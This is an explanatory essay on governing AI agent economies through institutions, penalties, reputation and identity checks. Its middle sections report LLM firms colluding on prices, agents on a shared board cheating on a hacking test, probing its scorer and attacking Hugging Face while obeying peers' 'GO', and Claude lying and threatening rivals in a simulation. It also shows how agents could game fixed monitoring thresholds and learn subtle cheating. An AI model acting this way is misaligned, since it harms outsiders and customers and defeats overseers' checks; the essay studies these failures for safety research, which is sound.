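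The arrangement fails if the bodies don't recognise one another's decisions. An arbitrator's ruling, for example, has no effect if the payment holder ignores it. Ruan found this weakness in the systems around OpenClaw, open-source software that people use to run their own agents. He derived 64 functions from a sociological theory of what every society needs and looked for public evidence of each. At most 19% were present, and he found no coordination between the institutions that perform them. Most of what existed was technical infrastructure, such as ways to communicate and pay.

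The percentage depends on the theory and on many yes-or-no judgements by a single author, whose alternative estimates range from 17% to 30%. Reid and colleagues also say that the identity registries and reputation systems for open environments are largely immature. They expect people to build and run the first ones, outside the control of the organisations whose agents depend on them. Inês's agent would therefore have to judge the reputation pool as well as the translator.

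### Plans for an agent economy

Other researchers have proposed institutions for whole economies of agents. According to *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), Tomašev and colleagues argued in 2025 that a safe agent economy needs markets that reward good behaviour and safeguards that hold agents accountable. These safeguards include unforgeable identities, tamper-proof records, and smart contracts, which are programs that check whether an agent has met the terms of a task.

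A smart contract could hold Inês's $400 and release it only when a file with all twelve chapters arrives. The missing chapter would then have blocked the payment without an arbitrator. But counting chapters is much easier to automate than judging whether the Korean is any good, so someone would still have to decide disputes about quality.

The Knight essay cites Chan and colleagues (2025) for the idea that a certificate issuer could verify an agent's abilities or its compliance with standards of conduct, as well as its identity. The essay notes that today's certificate authorities aren't designed to check how an agent behaves, and that agents lack robust protocols for verifying each other. An issuer would also have to confirm that the agent now running is the one it tested. Otherwise, the Seoul firm could obtain a certificate for a careful agent and then use a cheaper one.

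The rules for agents need not copy the rules for people. Tennenholtz and Madmon cite simulations of roads shared by human drivers and self-driving cars, in which well-designed rules, including some restrictions that applied only to the humans, reduced congestion. Ordinary speed limits, for example, allow for slow human reactions, which self-driving cars don't have.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, is putting nearly £50 million into *Scaling Trust*, a programme that attempts to build some of this. The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), describes the goal of letting agents make secure contracts with one another without intermediaries. In one example, a lender reads an applicant's financial history and then proves cryptographically that it has deleted the data. ARIA holds the institutional view in its purest form, since it thinks it can work on coordination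 separately from intelligence and alignment, and can start even with agents that are "stupid" or "misaligned".

ARIA plans to test its tools in an Arena, a physical site in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, operate machines and sell real products, while other teams earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA now expects the Arena to open in early 2027 instead of the third quarter of 2026, so it has produced no results yet.

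Some of the abilities that interest ARIA could also make agents harder to govern. Its thesis lists hidden communication as one of the advantages agents have over people. It lets agents conceal the nature of their dealings from oversight, which could protect a patient's privacy but could also help sellers fix prices.

ARIA's Alex Obadia and Nora Ammann also see institutions as unfinished. In *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (August 2026), they called for scientific, technological and institutional building blocks that would let people and machines thrive together.

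### Fines in a simulated market

Agents that sell the same goods can collude without a private channel. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs competed on price, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board when Anthropic removed all direct communication, so a ban on private messages would not have stopped them.

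Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether penalties could. Their market has two products and two firms, each run by a language model. In every round, each model decides how much of each product its firm makes. The more the firms make, the lower the price.

An example shows why the firms are tempted to collude. Its numbers come from the study by Lin and colleagues that this experiment aims to replicate. Suppose two firms both sell the same two products, and each product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity of that product on sale. The first product costs one firm 40 a unit to make and the other firm 50, and the second product has the reverse costs. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it can make for 40 and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about 63, and each firm earns a profit of 1,444 per round.

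If they divide the market instead, each makes 60 units of its cheap product and none of the other. The price rises to 70, and each earns 1,800. They don't have to discuss it, since each can see from the market's history that the other hasn't been selling its product.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with what competition would produce. In the example, a complete division of the market scores 4.

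The firms played under one of three regimes. Under the first, they had no rules. Under the second, their prompts banned collusion and market division, but nobody enforced the ban. Under the third, a program watched the public market data for signs of collusion. When it found them, it first warned the firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and as a last resort suspended it from the market. A firm that returned to competition could earn credits to reduce its fines. Every round, the firms also received a notice with their status and advice on how to recover.

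According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, penalties are sufficient to deter collusion if

*pS* ≥ π_C − π_N,

where *p* is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from the penalty, and π_C and π_N are a firm's profits per round from colluding and competing. In the example, dividing the market brings each firm an extra 356 per round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which is enough if the firm expects to pay it at least 56% of the time. A 75% fine is enough at 26%.

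The experiment included 90 runs under each regime. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash managed the firms, and each run used either two copies of one model or two different models.

| | No rules | Written ban only | Penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

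The written ban barely changed the score on average. With two copies of Grok-4 Fast, the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with two copies of GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Each of these averages covers only 15 runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. Penalties lowered the score for all six combinations of models.

This doesn't prove that written rules are useless for AI agents in general. The ban was part of a prompt that also asked for profit, and the models were not the strongest of their time. Training a model to refuse collusion might work better.

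The experiment also doesn't show why the penalties worked. Firms under the third regime could lose money, but they also got feedback every round, which firms with only the written ban did not. A fourth group that received the notices but paid no fines would have separated the two effects.

The penalties reduced collusion but didn't end it, and no run under any regime scored 0. The program issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Firms often colluded, paid the fines and then adjusted, instead of obeying from the start.

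A firm might also learn to collude just below the point at which the program reacts, because the program and the score use similar measures. One measure is the sum of the squares of the two firms' market shares. In the example, competition gives the stronger firm 64% of sales, so the sum is 0.54. The institution's rules count anything up to 0.65 as a recovery, which would allow that firm 77% of sales. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage such gaming and recommend that researchers look for loopholes.

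The institution could also see every firm's output and deduct fines directly from profits, powers that no one has on the open internet. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rules work in a marketplace with an operator, but much weaker evidence that they work between strangers such as Inês and the Seoul firm.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest also using an institution's rulings and penalties to train agents. The institution would supply the social pressure, and agents might learn to compete fairly before they enter a market. Nobody would have to design a separate test of good conduct, but agents would also learn the institution's mistakes.

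### Copying human governments

In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) modelled groups of agents on seven historical governments and gave them office tasks, such as drafting emails and managing calendars.

In the version based on Tang dynasty China, planners draft a proposal, a reviewer can send it back for revision, and six ministries carry it out in parallel. In the version based on Edo Japan, a coordinator divides the work among four autonomous domains. The Mongol version passes work along a chain, and the American one has five checkpoints, any of which can end the task. The table shows average percentage scores for four of the seven governments and for a single agent.

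| | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Tang China | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| Mongol Empire | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Edo Japan | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| United States | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |

Each model did best under a different government. The Tang version was best for MiniMax but worst for Gemini. With Kimi, the Tang reviewer kept rejecting proposals, up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps before it approved anything.

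On a second, harder set of 104 tasks, the gap between the best and worst arrangements shrank from nearly 60 points to about 10, and the rankings changed again. Fei and colleagues tested each combination of model, government and task set only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

This research is about getting work done, not whether agents treat one another honestly, and all the agents in a group serve the same user. Still, it gives designers of institutions a reason for caution, because a review procedure that suits one model can paralyse another. An arbitrator for agents might work well for years and then fail when traders switch to a new model.

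### When agents shape the registries

Agents that depend on an institution have reasons to influence it. Reid and colleagues list the capture of shared infrastructure by agent populations as a danger of multi-agent systems. This could happen even without fake accounts or any agent planning it.

If several identity issuers compete to sell certificates, firms will tend to choose the one that approves their agents fastest and asks the fewest questions, so strict issuers lose business. This could happen within days if firms let their agents choose the issuer. Issuers may also use agents to process applications, and an issuer's agent that runs on the same model as an applicant's may overlook the same faults.

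The Knight essay's own proposal has a similar weakness. The service that tells agents what is acceptable could refer hard questions to a human jury, but it could also give agents a prediction of the jury's decision, presumably made by a language model. Agents could then learn which wording gets a favourable answer.

The essay's safeguard is to keep checking the predictions against real cases that a jury has heard. This helps, but a busy service would need many such checks. A service that answers 10,000 questions a day and is too lenient in 1% of them gives 100 bad answers a day. A jury that rechecks 20 random answers a day would find one bad answer every five days on average. The jury would do better to concentrate on the questions with the most money at stake.

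Another defence is to keep language models out of enforcement. The program that detected collusion in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market used fixed formulas, so no firm could argue its way out of a fine. The rules were public, and the institution recorded every action in a log that it could add to but not delete from, so outsiders could check whether it had followed its own rules. But formulas can't judge a translation or a politician's letter. People also have to revise them when agents find loopholes, and agents could then try to influence the revision.

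Having several registries also makes capture harder, since an agent that corrupts one still has a bad record in the others. Inês's agent could insist on endorsements from two registries. This only helps if the registries are independent, which they aren't if they buy the same screening model.

All these replies work better while people still run the institutions and can replace them. As long as a human jury has the final say, someone can correct the capture of an institution.

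### Who may found an institution

It is unclear who could impose an institution on agents in an open environment, since a registry in Boston, for example, has no right to judge a firm in Seoul.

The Knight essay answers that an institution doesn't need authority over everyone. For most of human history, groups kept order without a central power to enforce rules. A trade association can set rules for those who choose to join, and retailers might do so because customers trust members more or because membership saves them the work of supervising their agents.

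Voluntary institutions are hard to start, however. Suppose members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. A meeting between two members is worth 10 to each, while one between two outsiders is worth only 6 because some of them cheat. If a share *x* of all traders are members and meetings are random, joining pays when

10*x* > 6(1 − *x*), which simplifies to *x* > 3/8.

Until the association includes three-eighths of the market, every new member loses by joining, even though everyone would be better off if everyone joined.

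A founder can overcome this if it already controls a large share of the trade, as an online marketplace, a payment company or a large government buyer might. But a company that can start an institution alone can also exploit it. ARIA warns that if agents have to deal through a shared platform, the platform controls their identities, the rules and the fees. It proposes developing open protocols that let agents deal directly instead. These prevent one company from owning the system, but they don't get the first three-eighths of traders to join.

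Governments have a stronger claim to set up institutions because they can make laws for the people and companies behind the agents. The essay compares this to the law that requires banks to turn away criminals. Portugal can't regulate a Korean firm in Seoul, but it could require Portuguese businesses to let their agents buy only from certified agents. The Seoul firm would then need a certificate to do business with Inês.

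This answers the objection within one country's market. But two governments may classify the same conduct differently. For example, Korea might require translators to keep copies of their work, while Portugal might require them to delete the copies. Hadfield and Weingast's model needs a single classification for each kind of conduct. Within a country, a higher court or a constitution can decide whose rule applies, but for Inês and the Seoul firm, the two governments would have to agree on whose rule applies.

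## Does social pressure among agents serve people or only the group?

A group of agents that rewards and punishes its own members may not answer to people, as governments still do when they disagree about whose rule applies. An agent under peer pressure learns to do what its peers reward. If those peers are all agents, it could become honest and generous towards them while overcharging a customer or breaking into a stranger's computer on their behalf. Critics of the second view think this is the likely result.

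In Anthropic's pricing experiment, competing sellers agreed on minimum prices. In the first round, one agent suggested cooperating because "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. The agent was being a good colleague to the other sellers, but the customers had no say in the deal.

The condition that makes honesty pay between partners also holds a cartel together. Suppose three sellers pay 10 a unit and share 60 customers equally, each of whom buys one unit per round at any price up to 15. If the sellers compete, the price falls to 11 and each earns 20 a round. If they agree on 15, each earns 100. A seller that breaks the agreement by charging 14 gets all 60 customers and earns 240 once, but the others then go back to competing and it earns 20 in every later round. As before, let δ be how much the next round counts compared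 with this one. Keeping the agreement pays if

100 / (1 − δ) ≥ 240 + 20δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 7/11 (about 64%).

Supporters of social pressure want agents to train in long relationships with partners who remember them. Those conditions also make this cartel more stable. Each customer pays 4 more per round, and the calculation does not include that loss.

The agents still matched each other's prices without a private channel, but this behaviour is harder to interpret. Sellers with equal costs would also end up at the same price if they competed fiercely, so it matters how far the price stayed above cost, which Anthropic's post doesn't report. Copies of one model may also choose the same price because they reason alike. Fines reduced collusion in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market, but that pressure came from an institution rather than from the other sellers.

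### The message board

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data, and OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

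Many of these agents had tasks that may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they had read the research paper describing the test and believed that an automated scorer would check their method. To fool the scorer, they tried to learn how it worked, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

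Judged only as cooperation, the result was impressive. Within days the agents had divided up the work and agreed on ways to claim a job, ask others to wait or veto a step. METR found that a small fraction of agents kept to their own tasks, but it noticed none doing so while urging others to do work that would help everyone. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but give the rest useful information. One agent promised to take part in such an experiment, then tried to delay it. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its run was already spoiled and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the group and appears to have decided to go ahead.

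Trainers hope social pressure will teach agents to keep promises and make sacrifices for others. These agents did both for one another, but this harmed a company that was not represented on the board.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One noted this, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second had no authority to give it.

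It is hard to say how much the peers' example mattered. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% once one agent confirmed a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers. Agents that joined later saw more peers taking part, but they also had a better chance of success, so either or both could have led them to join.

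METR also had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the labels carefully.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
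| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

Only a minority of the agents mentioned peers, which suggests that most would have had a reason to attack Hugging Face even without social pressure. But information about the scorer would have helped every agent that had an impossible task, so the same action usually helped both the agent and the group. The group's influence is easier to see in the experiments in which an agent lost its own run.

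METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none that did. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or saw no way to reach anyone. Others raised their concerns on the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority.

The group sometimes restrained its members. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the other agents for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. OpenAI also found agents that read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. Scruples can therefore spread between agents too. But the veto stopped only one email, the attack on the company continued, and the agents that left quietly did nothing to stop the rest.

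METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. They warn that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The broad course of events is well documented, but the evidence about motives is weaker.

### Whether training taught agents to defer

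OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed to the incident: cheating to earn reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Training agents to work together could explain the last two.

OpenAI trains its most capable models to delegate work to subagents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that models without the tool sometimes learned to improvise other channels, and that training then reinforced this. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data that agents should have kept separate, rose sharply.

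According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that training models as subagents is an important reason they defer to other agents. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains how this could happen. A subagent that ignores other agents' instructions, or refuses to use their tactics, usually makes its team less effective, so training removes those tendencies. If a model meets other agents mainly in such teams, it may come to treat every agent as an orchestrator or a teammate. It has had little reason to learn to check who sent an instruction, because in training the sender nearly always had the right to give it.

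The explanation is plausible but unproven. METR heard a similar suggestion from one researcher and did not investigate training. OpenAI's post links training with several agents to the unauthorised communication, but not explicitly to deference. The agents that found the board may also have been unusually easy to influence, because most were already looking for ways to cheat. A better test would train two copies of a model, only one of them with subagent work, and compare how often each obeys an agent with no authority.

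Anthropic's models have also coordinated without permission. Anderson cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. He thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, but this is unconfirmed. He would worry less if subagent training explained most of the behaviour than if models had learned a general strategy of recruiting other agents. A developer might fix a problem caused by subagent training by changing that one part of the training.

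Developers have strong reasons to do more training of this kind. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that agents working in parallel save time and solve harder problems, and expects developers to replace hand-written roles with training. It cites Anthropic's research product, in which a team of agents did 90% better than a single agent on an internal test while processing nearly four times as much text.

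### What each kind of training rewards

Anderson argues that developers can't avoid these problems just by choosing a different reward, because each kind of training encourages its own bad behaviour.

Suppose three agents write a program together. Under fully cooperative training, each gets 10 points if the program passes its tests. Any trick that gets a faulty program past the tests benefits all three, and an agent that exposes the trick loses 10 points. Anderson adds that agents with limited messaging will learn to write very tersely, perhaps in ways that people can't follow.

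A developer could instead divide the points according to how much each agent contributed. Agents then gain by claiming credit for others' work, or by hiding their own work until nobody else can take credit for it. If only the agent with the best program gets points, agents gain by sabotaging each other. Competitive training may also reward agents for gaining power over others.

Anderson notes that public information shows only subagent training so far, so his account of credit-based training is a prediction. Vending Bench Arena, the simulation of rival businesses, provides some evidence about competition. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist agents that try to exploit it, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the simulation. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8.

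This doesn't prove that resistance to exploitation caused the trouble, because Anthropic also blamed training specific to running a business. Still, training an agent to deal with rivals can strongly change how it treats others, as supporters of social pressure expect, and in this case the change was reversible. But although it is reasonable to want an agent that others can't cheat, the training produced one that cheated others.

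Anderson thinks that having another model watch for bad behaviour and penalise it won't be enough while the behaviour still brings high rewards. Suppose cheating earns 5 extra points, the penalty for getting caught is 12, and the monitor catches open cheating half the time but subtle cheating only 10% of the time. Open cheating then loses 1 point on average while subtle cheating gains 3.8, so the agent learns to cheat subtly.

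OpenAI is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and keep to their original task when persuasive peers urge them to abandon it. This addresses the kind of failure seen in the agent that obeyed "GO". But Anderson warns that pressure to resist manipulation could make agents hold more tightly to their current goals and become harder to correct. Agents therefore need to learn whose instructions to distrust and how much to distrust them.

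### How easily bad behaviour spreads

Anderson also worries that many agents could go wrong together. One agent might persuade the next, or something in a shared environment, such as a code repository they all read, might affect them all at once.

Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how bad ideas and behaviour spread between agents, and found the risks easy to mitigate for now. He adds that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would catch on among real agents. He also cites Weckbecker and colleagues (2026), who studied spread through subliminal associations. This would be much harder to filter because no single message would have to contain anything visibly wrong.

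A bad habit can be harder to stop on a shared board than in private conversations. A habit dies out if each agent that has it passes it on to fewer than one other on average. If an agent talks privately to 10 others and wins over a fifth of them, it converts two, so a filter has to stop just over half of its attempts. If it posts on a board with 500 readers and wins over only 2%, it converts ten, and the filter has to stop more than 90% of its posts. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, good behaviour also spread more easily where every agent heard every message. Stopping messages between agents does nothing if a shared file affects them all directly.

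Another reason for calm is that the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That may not be enough for very large groups. If half of the agents in a run of 10,000 would otherwise have misbehaved, a hundredfold drop would still leave 50. Even that few could matter, since a single agent started the main message board in July.

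### Making people members of the group

Supporters of social pressure can reply that nobody designed any of these groups to teach good conduct. The agents on the message board were trying to pass a test, the sellers had only their own profit to consider, and subagent training rewards a team for finishing its task. Anthropic is calling for environments that developers deliberately build, and those developers can decide who belongs to the group. Softmax's organic alignment depends on the same choice, because agents that care about their group protect people only if people belong to it.

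In the pricing example, the developer could let customers remember how the sellers treated them and leave. Suppose that customers who pay 15 never come back. The cartel then earns each seller 100 once and nothing afterwards, while fair prices earn 20 a round for as long as dealings last. Fair prices pay better if

20 / (1 − δ) > 100, which simplifies to δ > 0.8.

Long relationships now favour the customers, provided that they learn they have overpaid and have somewhere else to buy.

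People also need enough influence within the group. If nine agents and one person rate each action +1 or −1, an action that suits the agents and harms the person scores +8. To outweigh the agents, the person's rating would have to count more than nine times as much as an agent's, and more than 1,200 times as much in a group the size of the message board. A developer could give people a veto instead, but the group would then have a small chain of command.

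The developer could also reward dissent. Groups in the hidden-profile task often failed to use what only one agent knew. On the message board, agents that objected had nothing to gain by staying to argue. Suppose an agent earns *r* points for an objection that proves right and loses *c* points for one that proves wrong. If it thinks its objection has a probability *p* of being right, it should speak up when

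*pr* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

An agent that thinks a serious danger is only 10% likely will speak up only if *r* is more than nine times *c*. People would then get about nine false alarms for every real one at that level of confidence. That rate may be acceptable when agents could be about to attack another company, but not when they raise alarms before every change to a spreadsheet.

Agents also need a way to report to a person. Designers could build one into every agent's environment and reward the first agent to use it for good reason. OpenAI is already expanding the rewards it gives models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which would remove one of the main reasons agents looked for help on the message board.

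Critics can answer that every group leaves somebody out. An agent trained with customers in its group may learn to treat them well because they can reward it, and still break into the computers of an outsider it has never dealt with. Hugging Face was such an outsider.

### An experiment with outsiders

A developer could test the two views by training copies of one model under different kinds of social pressure, then measuring how the copies treat people who have no influence over them. The copies would work in groups of ten, running small businesses or repairing software.

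The first copy would receive rewards and penalties only from other agents. The second would be trained the same way, except that its groups would include people who could rate the agents and refuse to deal with them again. The third would also earn a reward whenever its objection to the group's plan proved right. For comparison, a fourth copy would do the same work without any ratings.

All four would then move to new tasks involving an outsider who cannot rate them, punish them or find out what they did, such as a stranger whose private files are on a server the group can reach. Some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly, but a shortcut would let the whole group succeed at the outsider's expense. The researchers would record how often groups took the shortcut, how often an agent objected and whether any agent told a person. They would also include harmless plans, because otherwise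 a useless agent that objects to everything would look safe.

The test could also show whether agents take a shortcut because their peers did or only because they know about it. The figures from July can't show this. Every agent would get the same description of the shortcut, but some would read it in a manual, while others would learn that two or twenty of their peers had already used it. If agents take the shortcut more often when more peers have used it, they are following the group.

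If the critics are right, training agents in a group with people will protect those people but leave outsiders no better off than training among agents alone, whereas if the supporters are right, outsiders will benefit too. The supporters' view would be hard to defend if agents trained only with other agents treated outsiders worse than agents trained without ratings did, and adding people to the group did not correct this.

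Agents in a group influence one another, so each group should count as one observation. With 200 groups for each copy, a fall in shortcuts from 40% to 20% would be more than four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance, while a fall to 35% would be only about one standard error. The developer should repeat each kind of training several times, because two runs of the same method can produce different models.

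Using real people is slow and expensive, so developers will be tempted to simulate customers with language models. Agents might then learn only what satisfies a simulated customer. Even if the training uses simulated people, the final tests should involve real ones.

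## Can reputation and punishment bind agents that can be copied?

A rating or penalty from peers, customers or an arbitrator influences an agent only if it reaches the agent that earned it. This is rarely a problem with people, because a person has one body and stays recognisably the same from year to year. But developers can fork or repurpose a software agent at will, as Anthropic notes.

The table shows how four operations disrupt institutions that count individuals. Copying starts another agent from the same model and instructions. Forking duplicates a running agent and its memory, so both agents share the same past. Deletion ends an agent, and self-improvement changes what it can do or how it behaves.

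| | Votes | Ratings and track records | Penalties and liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | One owner can cast many votes | Copies can praise one another | Banning one copy leaves the rest at work |
| Forking | Two agents claim one vote | Both claim the same past | It is unclear which one owes a debt |
| Deletion | A voter can vanish before the result affects it | A bad record disappears with the name | Nobody remains to pay or explain |
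| Self-improvement | The members admitted a different agent from the one now voting | The record describes an earlier agent | The penalty falls on a successor that may not have the fault |

The Seoul firm that sold Inês a translation could do all four in an afternoon. If its agent promised her a free correction and the firm then forked it, both agents would remember the promise and each could refer her to the other. If the firm deleted the agent, the only record of the promise might be in her own files.

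### A hundred agents with ten owners

Ten companies share a marketplace and vote on its rules. Nine of them run one agent each, and the tenth runs 91. With one vote per agent, the tenth company has 91 of the 100 votes and can set the rules alone. It would have a majority with ten agents. With one vote per principal, it has one vote in ten however many agents it starts.

Under the second rule, nine companies could vote to make the tenth pay all the marketplace's costs, even if the tenth does 91% of the trade, so the rule may be less fair than it looks. The tenth company could also register nine subsidiaries and outvote the others by ten to nine. Multiplying votes this way would be easier with agents, because starting one takes seconds, while registering a subsidiary takes paperwork and fees.

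The marketplace could instead give a company one vote for each dollar it deposits. Copying then gains nothing, because $91 carries the same weight in one account as in 91 accounts, but the richest company wins. A designer might try to reduce the advantage of wealth by giving each account votes equal to the square root of its deposit. A company with $100 in one account would then get ten votes, but it could get 100 votes by putting $1 in each of 100 accounts. Any rule that gives small accounts extra weight rewards whoever can open many of them. Unless the marketplace can check who is behind each account, it has to choose between votes that copying can multiply and votes in proportion to wealth.

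### Telling accounts apart

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur argued that such a check is practically impossible without a trusted authority. In a Sybil attack, a single actor poses as many. Douceur worked at Microsoft Research on networks that protect files by storing copies on several strangers' computers. The extra copies add no protection if one computer is posing as all of them.

In his model, computers know each other only through messages on a common network. Two of them can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one alone could not. For example, a tester can set a time limit and send each a different puzzle that takes a lot of trial and error to solve but only one step to check. If both answer in time, there are presumably two computers.

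Douceur proved that this test has severe limits. A computer with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can solve 1,000 puzzles in the time allowed and pass as 1,000 members. The tester also has to challenge everyone at the same time. Otherwise, even a weak computer can acquire any number of identities by solving one puzzle after another.

Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If three vouchers are enough, an attacker that gets three false members accepted can use them to admit any number of others. The members also have to test newcomers at the same time. If 90 honest members each test at a different time, even the weakest possible attacker can present one identity to the first three, another to the next three, and so on, until it has 30 identities.

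These results apply well to AI agents. Anyone can rent computing power, so the gap between the largest and smallest participants may be enormous. Testing personality or writing style instead would not work, because one model can write in many styles.

Certification by a trusted authority avoids these limits, but the authority must ensure that nobody gets two certificates. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for this. About half of the papers the survey reviewed either recommended certification or described the problem without solving it.

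Douceur's argument concerns keeping false identities out. A market may tolerate some of them if they have little influence, but early evidence from agent markets is not reassuring. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a system for registering and rating agents on public blockchains. On Ethereum, 81% of the valid agents that offered a service had feedback that the researchers flagged as coming from Sybil accounts. Among agents that also had other feedback, removing the flagged part cut the median score by 15.9 points. This doesn't prove that the agents' owners paid for the praise, since on Base, another blockchain, the false feedback was spread indiscriminately, but a customer who chose by score would have been misled either way. Reid and colleagues add that when agents compile a score from reports on one another, no operator is responsible for its accuracy.

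Better ranking formulas can reduce what agents gain by colluding. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated a clique of five to ten agents that mostly called one another in order to look popular. A ranking based only on usage gave the clique the most weight, while one that also considered competence, speed, cost and risk gave it much less. However, the simulated clique was slightly slower and riskier than average, and a clique that performed as well as the average agent would be harder to demote.

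*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rates sellers using payments instead of opinions. The researchers work at Circle, a payments company, and analysed 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total. A seller's rating depends on how its customers' payments connect it to sellers the buyer already trusts. A thousand false accounts that pay only one another have no such connection, so they must spend real money to gain influence.

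In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20% of everything those buyers had spent. Manipulation was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that relies on similar customers' choices, but an attacker will still pay the 20% if the fraud brings in more. The sums may also be small, since the payments averaged only nine cents. Manipulating the ratings seen by a buyer who has spent $10 may cost about $2.

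### The price of a fresh start

An agent can also misuse identities one at a time, by cheating, dropping its name and returning under a new one. Security researchers call this whitewashing. The usual defence is to treat every newcomer with suspicion, so that starting over puts an agent at a disadvantage.

Say an agent earns 3 a round from honest dealing and can gain an extra 2 by cheating once. After that it needs a new name, and newcomers earn 1 instead of 3 for their first *k* rounds. If each round counts for 0.9 of the one before, the fresh start costs

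2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᵏ) = 18 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ).

With one round of probation, the cheat loses 1.8, which is less than the 2 it gained, so it still benefits from cheating. Two rounds deter it because it would lose 3.42. But honest newcomers also go through probation. Counted from the day it joins, an honest agent loses 2 in its first round and 1.8 in its second, or 3.8 in total. Probation also can't deter large frauds. Even if it lasted forever, the cheat would lose only 18, so it would still gain from a fraud worth 20.

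It would be kinder to trust newcomers until one of them misbehaves, but this can fail in a large population where people make occasional mistakes. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population playing the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free. If nobody ever made a mistake, players could trust newcomers until someone cheated. But with 1,000 players who each slip up 1% of the time, about ten do so every round, so players would always distrust newcomers.

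Friedman and Resnick proved that, when mistakes are rare but do happen, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than making newcomers "pay their dues". Let α be the share of players who leave each round and make way for new ones. The dues then use up a share of the value of full cooperation equal to

α / (2 − α).

The loss is about 5% if players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), and 14% if they stay for only four. Markets full of agents that owners start for one job and then delete would therefore lose a lot to suspicion of newcomers. The problem persists in recent work. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) assumes that new identities are essentially free and calls newcomers' dues an inherent social cost.

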